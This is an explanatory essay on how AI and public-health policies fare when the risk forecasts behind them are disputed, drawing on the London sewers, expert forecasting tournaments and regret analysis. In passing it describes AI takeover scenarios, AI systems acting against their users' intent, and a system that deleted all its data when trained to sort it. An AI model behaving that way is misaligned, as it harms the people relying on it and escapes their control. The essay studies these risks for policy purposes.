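# When the Risk Forecast Behind a Policy Is Disputed: How Well the Policy Holds Up

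## What it means for a policy to rest on a forecast or a mechanism

Governments often defend a rule by pointing to a harm that has not happened yet. Their case includes a claim about how the harm would come about, or about how likely it is and how soon. Experts may dispute that claim for years. When new evidence weakens the claim, whoever decides whether to keep the rule must work out how much of the case depended on it. This problem arises in public health and in the regulation of artificial intelligence.

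Suppose lawmakers forbid AI companies to publish the weights of their most capable models, the files of learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines. Their only justification is that such a model could help a person with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. Then a trial suggests that the help is small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience who spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models of the time with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Should the lawmakers repeal the rule?

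It depends on what the trial has cast doubt on. A *mechanism* is the series of causal steps by which a harm would come about. Here, an attacker without the necessary skill asks a model for help, the advice gets the attacker through laboratory work that would otherwise have failed, and the attacker makes and releases the agent. A *forecast* is a claim about whether, when or how severely something will happen, and it need not include a mechanism. Someone might expect an AI-assisted attack by 2035 because a survey of experts suggested one, without having any view about the steps. A *justification* is a reason given for the policy. It may cite a mechanism or a forecast, or neither, as when a supporter says that companies should answer for what they publish.

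In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing when a plan's success depends heavily on it, and treats its chance of failing separately. A plan for a dinner for two depends heavily on the companion being free, but that assumption is shaky for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. For a policy, a *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would require a significant change in the policy. The release rule has at least two: that the model adds to what a novice can do, and that the rule keeps the model away from people who would misuse it. The trial bears only on the first. If the lawmakers had also defended the rule as a protection against AI-assisted hacking, the biological claim might not be load-bearing, because the preamble might be all that had to change if it failed.

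### Weakened and refuted mechanisms

Evidence refutes a mechanism if it shows that one of the steps does not happen, and weakens it if it makes a step less likely or its effect smaller. The trial by Hong and colleagues weakened the mechanism it tested. Only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to tell a small effect from none. When the researchers pooled all five laboratory tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a far larger gain on biology problems that novices solve at a computer,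 from about 5% accuracy to over 17%.

How much the trial weakens the case for the mechanism depends on how strongly its defenders stated it. The trial largely refutes the claim that the chatbots of 2025 would turn untrained people into competent virologists. The completion rate for the core sequence of tasks was 6.6%, and even with a 2.35-fold improvement, the upper end of the researchers' estimate, more than four novices in five would still fail. The weaker claim that chatbots add something to the danger could still be true. The trial measured *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, so the comparison group had the internet. How much a modest addition matters depends on how many people would try to make a weapon, which a laboratory trial cannot forecast.

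### Three ways for a policy to be vulnerable

"Vulnerable" can mean three things here, and arguments about disputed forecasts tend to slide between them.

A policy may stop being worth its cost when the estimated risk falls. If the feared event has probability *p* and the policy would avert a loss *L* if it happened, the expected benefit is *pL*. The policy is worth its cost *C* as long as *pL* is greater than *C*, so the *break-even probability* is *C/L*. A hypothetical rule that costs $1 billion a year and would avert a loss of $200 billion breaks even at 0.5% a year. A regulator who reads the trial and halves an estimate from 2% to 1% should still keep the rule, but one who halves an estimate from 0.8% to 0.4% on the same evidence should drop it, because the new estimate is below the break-even probability.

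A court may also strike down a policy, or a legislature may repeal it, because its stated justification no longer holds. This could happen even to a rule that is still worthwhile, if its text includes a claim that opponents can now disprove. And a rule that is no longer worthwhile may remain in force for a long time because the law doesn't tie it to its original justification.

A policy may also lose political support even if nobody shows that it would do more harm than good or that it has a legal defect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe the opposition to California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars and advocates of progress. In the two writers' experience, many of the scholars and advocates objected mainly that the state was overstepping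 its legitimate authority, because the reasons given for the bill could not convince people who did not share its unstated premises. This account comes from people with a side in the debate, and no survey backs it.

### Robust and multiply justified policies

A *robust policy* works acceptably well across many possible futures, including those in which its main assumption is false. A *no-regret policy* meets a stricter test: it is worth having even if the feared scenario never occurs. A *multiply justified policy* has several distinct reasons behind it. A policy with four reasons can sometimes lose one and still be justified. But reasons that share an assumption can all fail if that assumption is false, so a long list of reasons is weaker evidence of robustness than people often take it to be.

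*Nonproliferation policies*, for example, limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on publishing weights. Their advocates have invoked chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, so the policies could still be justified if any one of these threats proved unfounded. But all four justifications depend on the restrictions keeping the capability out of the wrong hands. If someone leaks the weights of a leading model, the restriction on that model fails against all four threats at once. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose these policies, add that relying on them draws attention away from the downstream defences a society would need after a leak. A supporter could answer that a barrier that holds for a few years provides useful time, which may well make the policy worthwhile, though it would still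 not be robust to a leak.

Controls on dangerous biological materials and equipment rest on far fewer reasons, essentially the danger of bioterrorism, which a person can accept without any opinion about AI. The controls make it harder for terrorists to get a weapon whether AI turns out to give them a great deal of help or none. Robustness is always relative to some assumption, though. These controls are robust to a mistake about AI, but they would be a waste of effort if bioterrorism itself posed no danger.

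| Policy | Reasons for it | Assumption in doubt | If the assumption is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonproliferation | Several: biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | Restrictions keep powerful AI from dangerous actors | Little protection against any of the threats |
| Controls on dangerous materials and equipment | One: bioterrorism | AI makes bioterrorism easier | Still useful |
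| Hardening critical infrastructure | Several: ordinary attackers, attackers with AI, misbehaving AI systems | AI systems may act against their users' intent | Still useful |
| A release limit defended only by the threat of novice weapon-makers | One | AI gives novices substantial help | Cost with little benefit |

The difference matters most under *deep uncertainty*, when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. They can all accept the formula for the break-even probability and still be unable to tell whether the actual probability is above or below that threshold.

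### False reasons and the London sewers

A policy that rests on a mistaken mechanism can still do good in a way its designers did not expect, and the standard example is the sewers of Victorian London.

For much of the nineteenth century, most doctors believed that disease came from *miasma*, air corrupted by sewage, corpses or rotting matter (Halliday, 2001, *Death and miasma in Victorian London*). The physician John Snow argued from 1849 that cholera travelled in drinking water, but an official committee considered and rejected the idea after the epidemic of 1854. In the hot summer of 1858, during the "Great Stink", the Thames, which received London's sewage, smelled so bad that lawmakers fled Parliament. According to the German broadcaster DW, they took just 18 days to pass a law providing £3 million for new sewers. The Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London's first super sewer*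 explains that people believed the smell itself spread disease. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette built a network that intercepted the sewage before it reached the river in the city and carried it to distant outfalls.

Cholera came from a bacterium that passes from excrement into drinking water, not from the smell. The sewers protected public health by helping to keep excrement out of the water, and the last epidemic, in 1866, is the best evidence of this. Halliday (1997), in *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*, describes how most of the network was in operation by that summer, but the low-level sewer for part of the East End was unfinished. Sewage from the district ran into the River Lea, where the incoming tide could carry it up towards a reservoir of the East London Water Company. The company had several times let water from an old uncovered reservoir into its supply.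 Over two months, 93% of the city's cholera deaths occurred in areas that the company served wholly or in part. Stepney, in the East End, lost 116 people in every 10,000, compared with 18 in London as a whole. The London figure had been 62 in 1849. A permanent pumping station for the unfinished sewer opened in 1868, and London had no further cholera epidemics.

Some of the credit belongs to an Act of 1852 as well as to the sewers. The Act required the water companies to filter their water, and those on the Thames to draw it from above the river's tidal reach. In 1866 the East End had both an unfinished sewer and a water company that was breaking the Act, so we cannot use the epidemic to work out how much credit each reform deserves.

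The miasma theory did not reliably lead to good policy either. Greenhalgh (2021), in *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, points out that in the 1840s and 1850s the authorities acted on the same theory when they banned cesspits in towns and sent refuse from houses and streets straight into the rivers. This removed the smell from people's homes but put sewage into their drinking water. The same false belief therefore led to a measure that spread cholera and, a few years later, to one that helped to end it. The measures differed in where they sent the sewage, which greatly affected the water supply but was much less important under the miasma theory.

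*Causal narratives in public health* distinguishes the mechanisms by which a disease arises from the mechanisms by which prevention works. The backers of London's sewers misunderstood how cholera arose but paid for something that prevented it anyway. They were lucky that believers in foul air and believers in foul water both had reason to get sewage out of the central Thames. If Parliament had learned in 1862 that smells do not cause cholera, and had therefore cancelled the works, more Londoners would probably have died. But the same discovery would have been an excellent reason to stop emptying cesspits into rivers. When the stated reason for a policy turns out to be false, someone has to look for other ways the policy might work, and there may not be any.

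Some measures against cholera did not depend on which theory of its cause was right. *The Final Catastrophe* (Luckin, 1977) describes a campaign by London's medical officers for a constant supply of piped water, to replace an intermittent one that households had to store in butts and cisterns. Under the miasma theory, vapours from a dirty cistern mixed with impure air and produced disease, while under the water theory people caught the disease by drinking the water. Either theory justified a constant supply, so a person could support it without taking sides.

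In the same epidemic, the water law held up legally and politically even though the science of cholera was disputed. Most medical officers in 1866 still doubted that water was the decisive carrier, and the East London company cited their authority in its defence. Then its engineer admitted that the company had drawn on unfiltered water when demand was high. The Board of Trade, the government department in charge, found a breach of the 1852 Act, although its inspector would not name the water as the main cause of the deaths. The company could not escape the Act by disputing how cholera spread, because the breach did not depend on what had caused the disease. According to Luckin, the debate over London's water at the time of the Act had been more about political and economic control than about disease. Anger at the engineer's admission led to demands for stricter control of the companies, without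 any general conversion to Snow's theory.

### Three positions

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what a government should do while the forecast is in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Others hold that a grave enough scenario warrants a policy aimed specifically at it, even if its probability is modest, because measures that suit every future may do too little if that scenario occurs. A third view is that governments should build up their capacity to respond and write *conditional rules*, whose obligations begin, tighten or lapse when specified evidence appears. These rules would use what Dewar calls *signposts*, which are observable signs that an assumption is failing.

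## The case for policies that still help if the forecast is wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI could do serious harm. They deny that anyone can reliably estimate the chance that it will end humanity, but they think a government can do a lot about the danger without such an estimate.

### Why they distrust the probabilities

A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events, a reliable model of how the event comes about, or a record of good forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have none of this support.

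Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical forecasts are harder. No country had left the euro as of 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggests treating a Greek exit as a case of failed negotiation or of withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

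With a good model, forecasters can estimate the risk of an event that nobody has recorded. No one has recorded a very large asteroid striking the Earth, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of such impacts from thousands of small ones. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. For AI, researchers have estimated how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that a machine of similar ability would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the machine.

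A good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster, partly because skill at calling elections may not carry over to an event unlike any election. The usual scoring methods also barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is better, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their scores, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

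The two forecasters differ only on events with a probability below the 1% floor, ε, and these make up a fraction ε of all events. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, their expected scores on these events differ by about ε. Averaged over all events, the gap is about ε², or one ten-thousandth. Luck moves the average of *N* scores by about √(0.1/*N*). For this to be much smaller than ε², *N* must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, *N* must be of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

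These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Testing people on rare events is therefore possible, but it is hard to find a thousand that resemble human extinction from AI closely enough for the test to be informative, which is the reference class problem again.

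Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they affect the estimates.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Supporters of these policies point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Specialists in various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, were rewarded for accuracy and for persuading each other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave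 figures too close to zero to see on the institute's chart. The gap between those two quarters is at least a hundredfold, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The specialists and superforecasters also disagreed about the risk of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median specialist put it at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results.

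Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who trusts these numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that specialists forecast less accurately. Results from the tournament have since weakened that advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them overall. Their track records therefore give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

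More recent forecasts vary just as much, partly because they concern different things. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts give a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article, the institute asked them in late spring 2026 about AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population. This outcome is broader than extinction and the dates are earlier than 2100, so the figures can't show whether expert opinion has changed since 2022. The institute contrasts them with an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, which it reports as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

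A survey of 272 AI risk experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland looks more alarming. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends, and five of them more than 10% likely to do so even with reasonable countermeasures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). But the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than the death of one person in ten. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could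 Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*.

If a government used these numbers in a break-even calculation, the result would depend on which experts it chose. A restriction worth its cost only if the chance of extinction by 2100 is at least 1% would be justified by the AI experts' median from 2022 but not by the superforecasters' median. The size of the loss is just as hard to settle. If it includes every life that might ever be lived, as some people believe, almost any probability of extinction would justify almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

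### The argument from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection would apply even if a forecaster happened to have the right number. An official who restricts what people may do because of a probability owes them an explanation, and the forecaster has to supply it. This objection rests on a principle they attribute to liberal democracy, which is that a state should not limit freedom because of a contested belief that a reasonable person could reject.

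The principle is strongest against measures such as a ban on publishing model weights, which would take something valuable from companies and researchers who have done no harm. It is much weaker against public spending on defences, which restricts no one. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore oppose licences for AI models and support research into AI risks without changing their view of how likely those risks are. They also see a use for forecasts about nearer, better-defined questions, such as AI's effects on employment, where forecasters can build a track record and a wrong forecast does less harm.

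It isn't clear who can invoke the principle, though. Someone who fears AI could say that the belief that its dangers are negligible is also contested, and that nobody asked their permission to run the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give priority to the person a law would restrict over the person an unrestricted technology might hurt. This priority is easiest to accept when the restriction is heavy and the danger is speculative. It gets harder to accept as evidence of the danger accumulates, because fewer reasonable people can reject a belief that has good evidence behind it.

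### Policies that tolerate a false assumption

In the newsletter essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments instead adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This tests policies only against a forecast that is too high. A reader asked in the comments whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. The criterion in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute covers both cases, because it asks that policies stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their key assumptions prove false.

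They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to a compromise between people who fear superintelligence and people who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies. They reject a compromise because a measure that protects against one danger can worsen the other. Concentrating AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also give those few more power over everyone else. Spreading AI widely would limit that power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They sort the proposals for building resilience into four groups.

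- **Broad social resilience** means protecting institutions that AI could weaken, including the free press and fair labour markets. Other shocks threaten these too.
- **Capacity for later decisions** includes research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, and transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems.
- **Direct defences** include early warning systems, the reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders, such as software developers, to use AI themselves.
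- **Wider distribution of AI** includes competition between developers, openly released models and a variety of regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on them. They don't claim this for wider distribution, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still want governments to pursue wider distribution cautiously and be ready to change course.

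Publishing a model's weights is hard to justify by their own criterion, because it is beneficial if AI is a normal technology but possibly disastrous if it isn't, and no government can recall the copies afterwards. The policy depends on their forecast being right, as a ban would depend on the opposite forecast. The other three groups of policies meet the criterion much better, although calling a policy "no regret" means that it would be beneficial, not that it deserves a particular level of spending. A government with a limited budget must still choose between early warning systems and support for newspapers.

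RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on national security, reaches a similar position in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026). The paper starts from the strong disagreement among experts about AI's speed and risks and concludes that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy.

### Why they think nonproliferation is brittle

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons besides the danger of a leak to expect that limits on who may have powerful AI will not last. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and they share their methods. The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so regulators who begin by monitoring a few large data centres would have to monitor more and smaller ones each year. Criminals can ignore licensing rules, so the burden falls on law-abiding companies.

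They also think the limits would create new weaknesses. If most applications ran on the same few models, a flaw in one model would expose every application that uses it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies could build leading models, only their employees would have the access that some safety research needs.

They take the argument further in their 2026 essays. In one for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answer the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They give three marks of an extraordinary measure: it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. They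 don't reject every measure on this scale. They consider export controls on chips modest, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Their argument depends on how long a restriction can delay the spread of AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they judge that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a restriction can delay the spread by only months, someone has to use those months to strengthen hospitals, power grids and small government offices. If a government instead tries to keep the restriction in place indefinitely, they expect its controls to expand from licences to limits on what researchers may publish. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption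 software through export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The encryption case shows that a government can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that Americans accepted more surveillance after dynamite came into use. Their evidence from computer security is stronger. Programs that search for software flaws have far outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they could run these programs on their own systems and fix the flaws they found. The transition was still rough, with fifteen-year-olds able to knock major websites offline for a time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI might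 upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation built around these ideas. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want tests that would give early warning of it. Their central recommendation is still resilience, which they present as the most neglected part of a wider set of defences that includes making AI systems follow human intentions. None of this depends on AI progress being slow.

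### Testing a policy across many futures

To apply their criterion, someone has to find out how a policy would perform if its assumptions were false. *Robust decision making* is a method for finding this out. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for decisions under deep uncertainty, including those in which the parties cannot agree on what counts as a good result.

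The analysts begin by listing the available actions, the uncertainties outside the government's control, the possible causal links between them, and several measures of success, since the parties value different things. They then propose a policy and use a computer to calculate how it would perform in hundreds to millions of futures, each with its own assumptions. They try to include every future that present knowledge can't rule out, even doubtful ones, because omitting an important future does more damage than including an impossible one. Next they use the computer to search for the futures in which the policy does badly, and look for what those futures have in common. They revise the policy to address that weakness and test it again. They repeat this cycle until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy, according to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*.

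The method needs a way to say how badly a policy does, and Lempert and colleagues use *regret*. This is the difference between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved in that same future. If *V*(*j*, *f*) is the value of policy *j* in future *f*, then

regret(*j*, *f*) = max over all policies *k* of *V*(*k*, *f*) − *V*(*j*, *f*).

A policy has zero regret in a given future if no other policy would have done better in it. A robust policy has small regret in a wide range of futures.

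The table applies this to three policies against AI-assisted attacks, using invented figures. Each figure is the net benefit compared with doing nothing, in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI helps attackers little | AI helps them greatly and restrictions hold | AI helps them greatly and the weights leak | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict release | −20 (25) | 100 (0) | −20 (80) | 80 |
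| Build resilience | 5 (0) | 60 (40) | 60 (0) | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 (5) | 0 (100) | 0 (60) | 100 |

Building resilience has the smallest maximum regret, even though restriction does far better in the middle column. Suppose the government addresses that weakness by adding a short delay before each release so that defenders can prepare, and the combined policy is worth −3, 85 and 55 in the three futures. Its regrets are 8, 15 and 5. The combined policy is close to the best in every future, though never the best. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each future is.

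The bottom row shows a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's criterion. Doing nothing is harmless by definition in this table, so it satisfies "at least not harmful", but it has the largest regret of the three. Regret is the more demanding test because it counts a missed opportunity as a failure. It is also a better way to state their critics' common complaint that robust measures do too little in the severe case.

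But the answer depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. Without the leak, the largest regret from restricting release falls from 80 to 25, and restriction beats resilience. The answer also depends on the size of the losses. If restriction were worth more than $140 billion in the middle column, it would have a smaller maximum regret than resilience even with the leak included. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the largest regret can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and that participants can manipulate the result by misstating their views. They therefore examine regret across many futures and many sets of values, and report where the chosen policy still fails. Their own study of economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century found no fixed policy that was robust. They chose one that could adjust over time, but still found a future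 in which it did badly.

### Doubting the numbers while rejecting restrictions

In the newsletter essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. In 2025 they add that it is uncertain even whether AI policies will help or harm, but then argue that most nonproliferation measures make AI risks worse in the long run. This is a difficulty for their position, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they know what raises it. The reader who wanted policies to work at high levels of risk also raised this objection, noting that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

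They could reply that we can know the direction of an effect without knowing the size of the risk. A person can be confident that smoke alarms save lives without knowing how often houses burn down. Similarly, reliance on a few models creates shared weaknesses whatever the probability of extinction. But a supporter of restrictions can use the same reasoning to argue that if fewer people have access to a dangerous model, fewer can misuse it. Both effects are probably real, and we can't tell which is larger without the magnitudes that Narayanan and Kapoor call unknowable.

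Narayanan and Kapoor give their best answer in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology essay, where they explain why they examine the reasons that forecasts might be too high and set aside the reasons they might be too low. They say that people are using high estimates to justify limits on freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those people. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor need only show that nobody has made an adequate case for restrictions, not that restrictions would do harm, and the wide spread of the forecasts strongly supports that claim. The answer is consistent, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the one they often draw. It implies that a government lacks the grounds to restrict AI now, but not that restriction would backfire, and it will not persuade anyone who rejects the principle of legitimacy behind it.

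The 2026 reply to Thompson strengthens the answer by comparing restriction with resilience, which is supposed to deal with the same danger less intrusively. A restriction is harder to justify if a less intrusive measure would work. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a handful of companies by itself. If governments do not build resilience, the alternative to restriction is doing nothing. Without resilience in the table above, the largest regret from restricting release is 20, and the largest from doing nothing is still 100.

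## The case for acting on a specific scenario

People who want a policy aimed at one scenario can accept that nobody knows how likely it is and still think a large enough possible loss is a reason to act. Tokson (2024), a law professor, makes this case against Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson imagines a new technology that most researchers in the field think is likely to be dangerous. Scientists tell an agency that it could do enormous harm, but they cannot quantify the risk. Tokson argues that the agency should not have to wait for a precise number, since governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without one. Tokson adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of legitimacy, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing law.

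### Choosing by the worst outcome

American agencies normally have to defend a significant regulation by comparing its costs with its benefits. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes deep uncertainty as a major blind spot of this method, because the standard techniques require reasonably confident probability estimates. A regulator who uses *maximin* doesn't need probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson writes that many scholars of regulation accept such precaution when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and that AI is a prime example. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends similar reasoning to international law, where the precautionary principle could in theory require states to regulate AI while the science is unsettled.

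Ignoring probabilities can lead a regulator to spend far more on a precaution than its expected benefit. Suppose a rule costs *C* and would completely avert a loss *L*. The worst outcome is losing *C* with the rule and *L* without it, so a regulator following maximin would adopt the rule whenever *C* is smaller than *L*. A cost-benefit analysis would also require the probability of the disaster to exceed the break-even level, *C/L*. Under maximin, a government could spend $199 billion to avert a $200 billion loss that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the approach "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In that situation, as Sunstein notes, conventional cost-benefit analysis may also favour eliminating them, so the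 regulator hardly needs maximin.

Tokson's word "nontrivial" excludes the one-in-a-million case, but someone has to judge whether a risk is trivial. A rough judgement may be enough. Sunstein observes in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that analysts can sometimes put the risk of a catastrophe between 1% and 10% without being able to say more. That range would justify any measure with a break-even probability below 1%. For AI, though, the range is itself disputed, since the forecasts described earlier run from almost zero to more than 12%.

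One of Tokson's two grounds for thinking the risk from AI is nontrivial is a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives the share as 38% to 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers, so "majority" fits only the top of the range. Tokson's argument would still hold if only two in five researchers gave that estimate, provided their opinions are informative, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

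The other reason to act on a specific scenario is that forecasters can split extinction into steps: people build an AI with general abilities beyond their own, its goals conflict with theirs, and it wipes them out. Each step has partial precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted all of it. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. But multiplying also compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to about 22%. The precedents make the scenario easier to take seriously, but they don't narrow that range much.

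Maximin may not even favour a restriction. The table below shows total outcomes in billions of dollars, using the same invented figures as the earlier comparison of three policies. Doing nothing is assumed to cost $200 billion if AI helps attackers greatly.

| Policy | AI helps attackers little | AI helps them greatly and restrictions hold | AI helps them greatly and the weights leak | Worst outcome |
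| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict release | −20 | −100 | −220 | −220 |
| Build resilience | 5 | −140 | −140 | −140 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −200 | −200 | −200 |

Resilience has the least bad worst outcome. Restriction has the most severe one, because after a leak the government has paid for the restriction and suffers the attacks anyway. If a leak were impossible, restriction would be the best option. Supporters of a measure aimed at a specific scenario therefore have to show both that the scenario is severe and that the measure would work if it came true.

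### Pascal's wager and opposite precautions

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues from stakes alone that the harm from AI could be so large that its size matters far more than its probability. This version of the argument is the most open to comparison with Pascal's wager, because if the loss can be arbitrarily large, evidence about its probability stops mattering. An opponent could use the same reasoning to argue that a restriction might prevent the AI research that would have stopped a plague from killing everyone. Both arguments multiply a tiny probability by an immense loss, and a small change in either guess reverses the recommendation.

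Supporters of action can avoid this by using a modest estimate of the loss and a sceptic's probability. If they count only the roughly eight billion people alive now and use the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, the expected loss is about 30 million lives. A measure that removed one-hundredth of the risk would save about 300,000 lives in expectation, which would justify considerable expense. This calculation doesn't rely on infinite value or future generations, but it does require trusting the 0.38% and knowing that the measure would lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both, but these objections are different from the charge that the argument is a Pascal's wager.

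Another objection is that precaution can recommend opposite actions. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, including inaction, so a person who tried to take precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. Restricting AI could concentrate power in a few companies, while leaving it unrestricted could arm terrorists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models countries choosing between safety and a race to build superintelligence. In the model, a leading country pauses if it is likely to win and fears catastrophe enough. But a country that regarded defeat by a rival as the worst outcome could apply the same maximin rule and decide to race.

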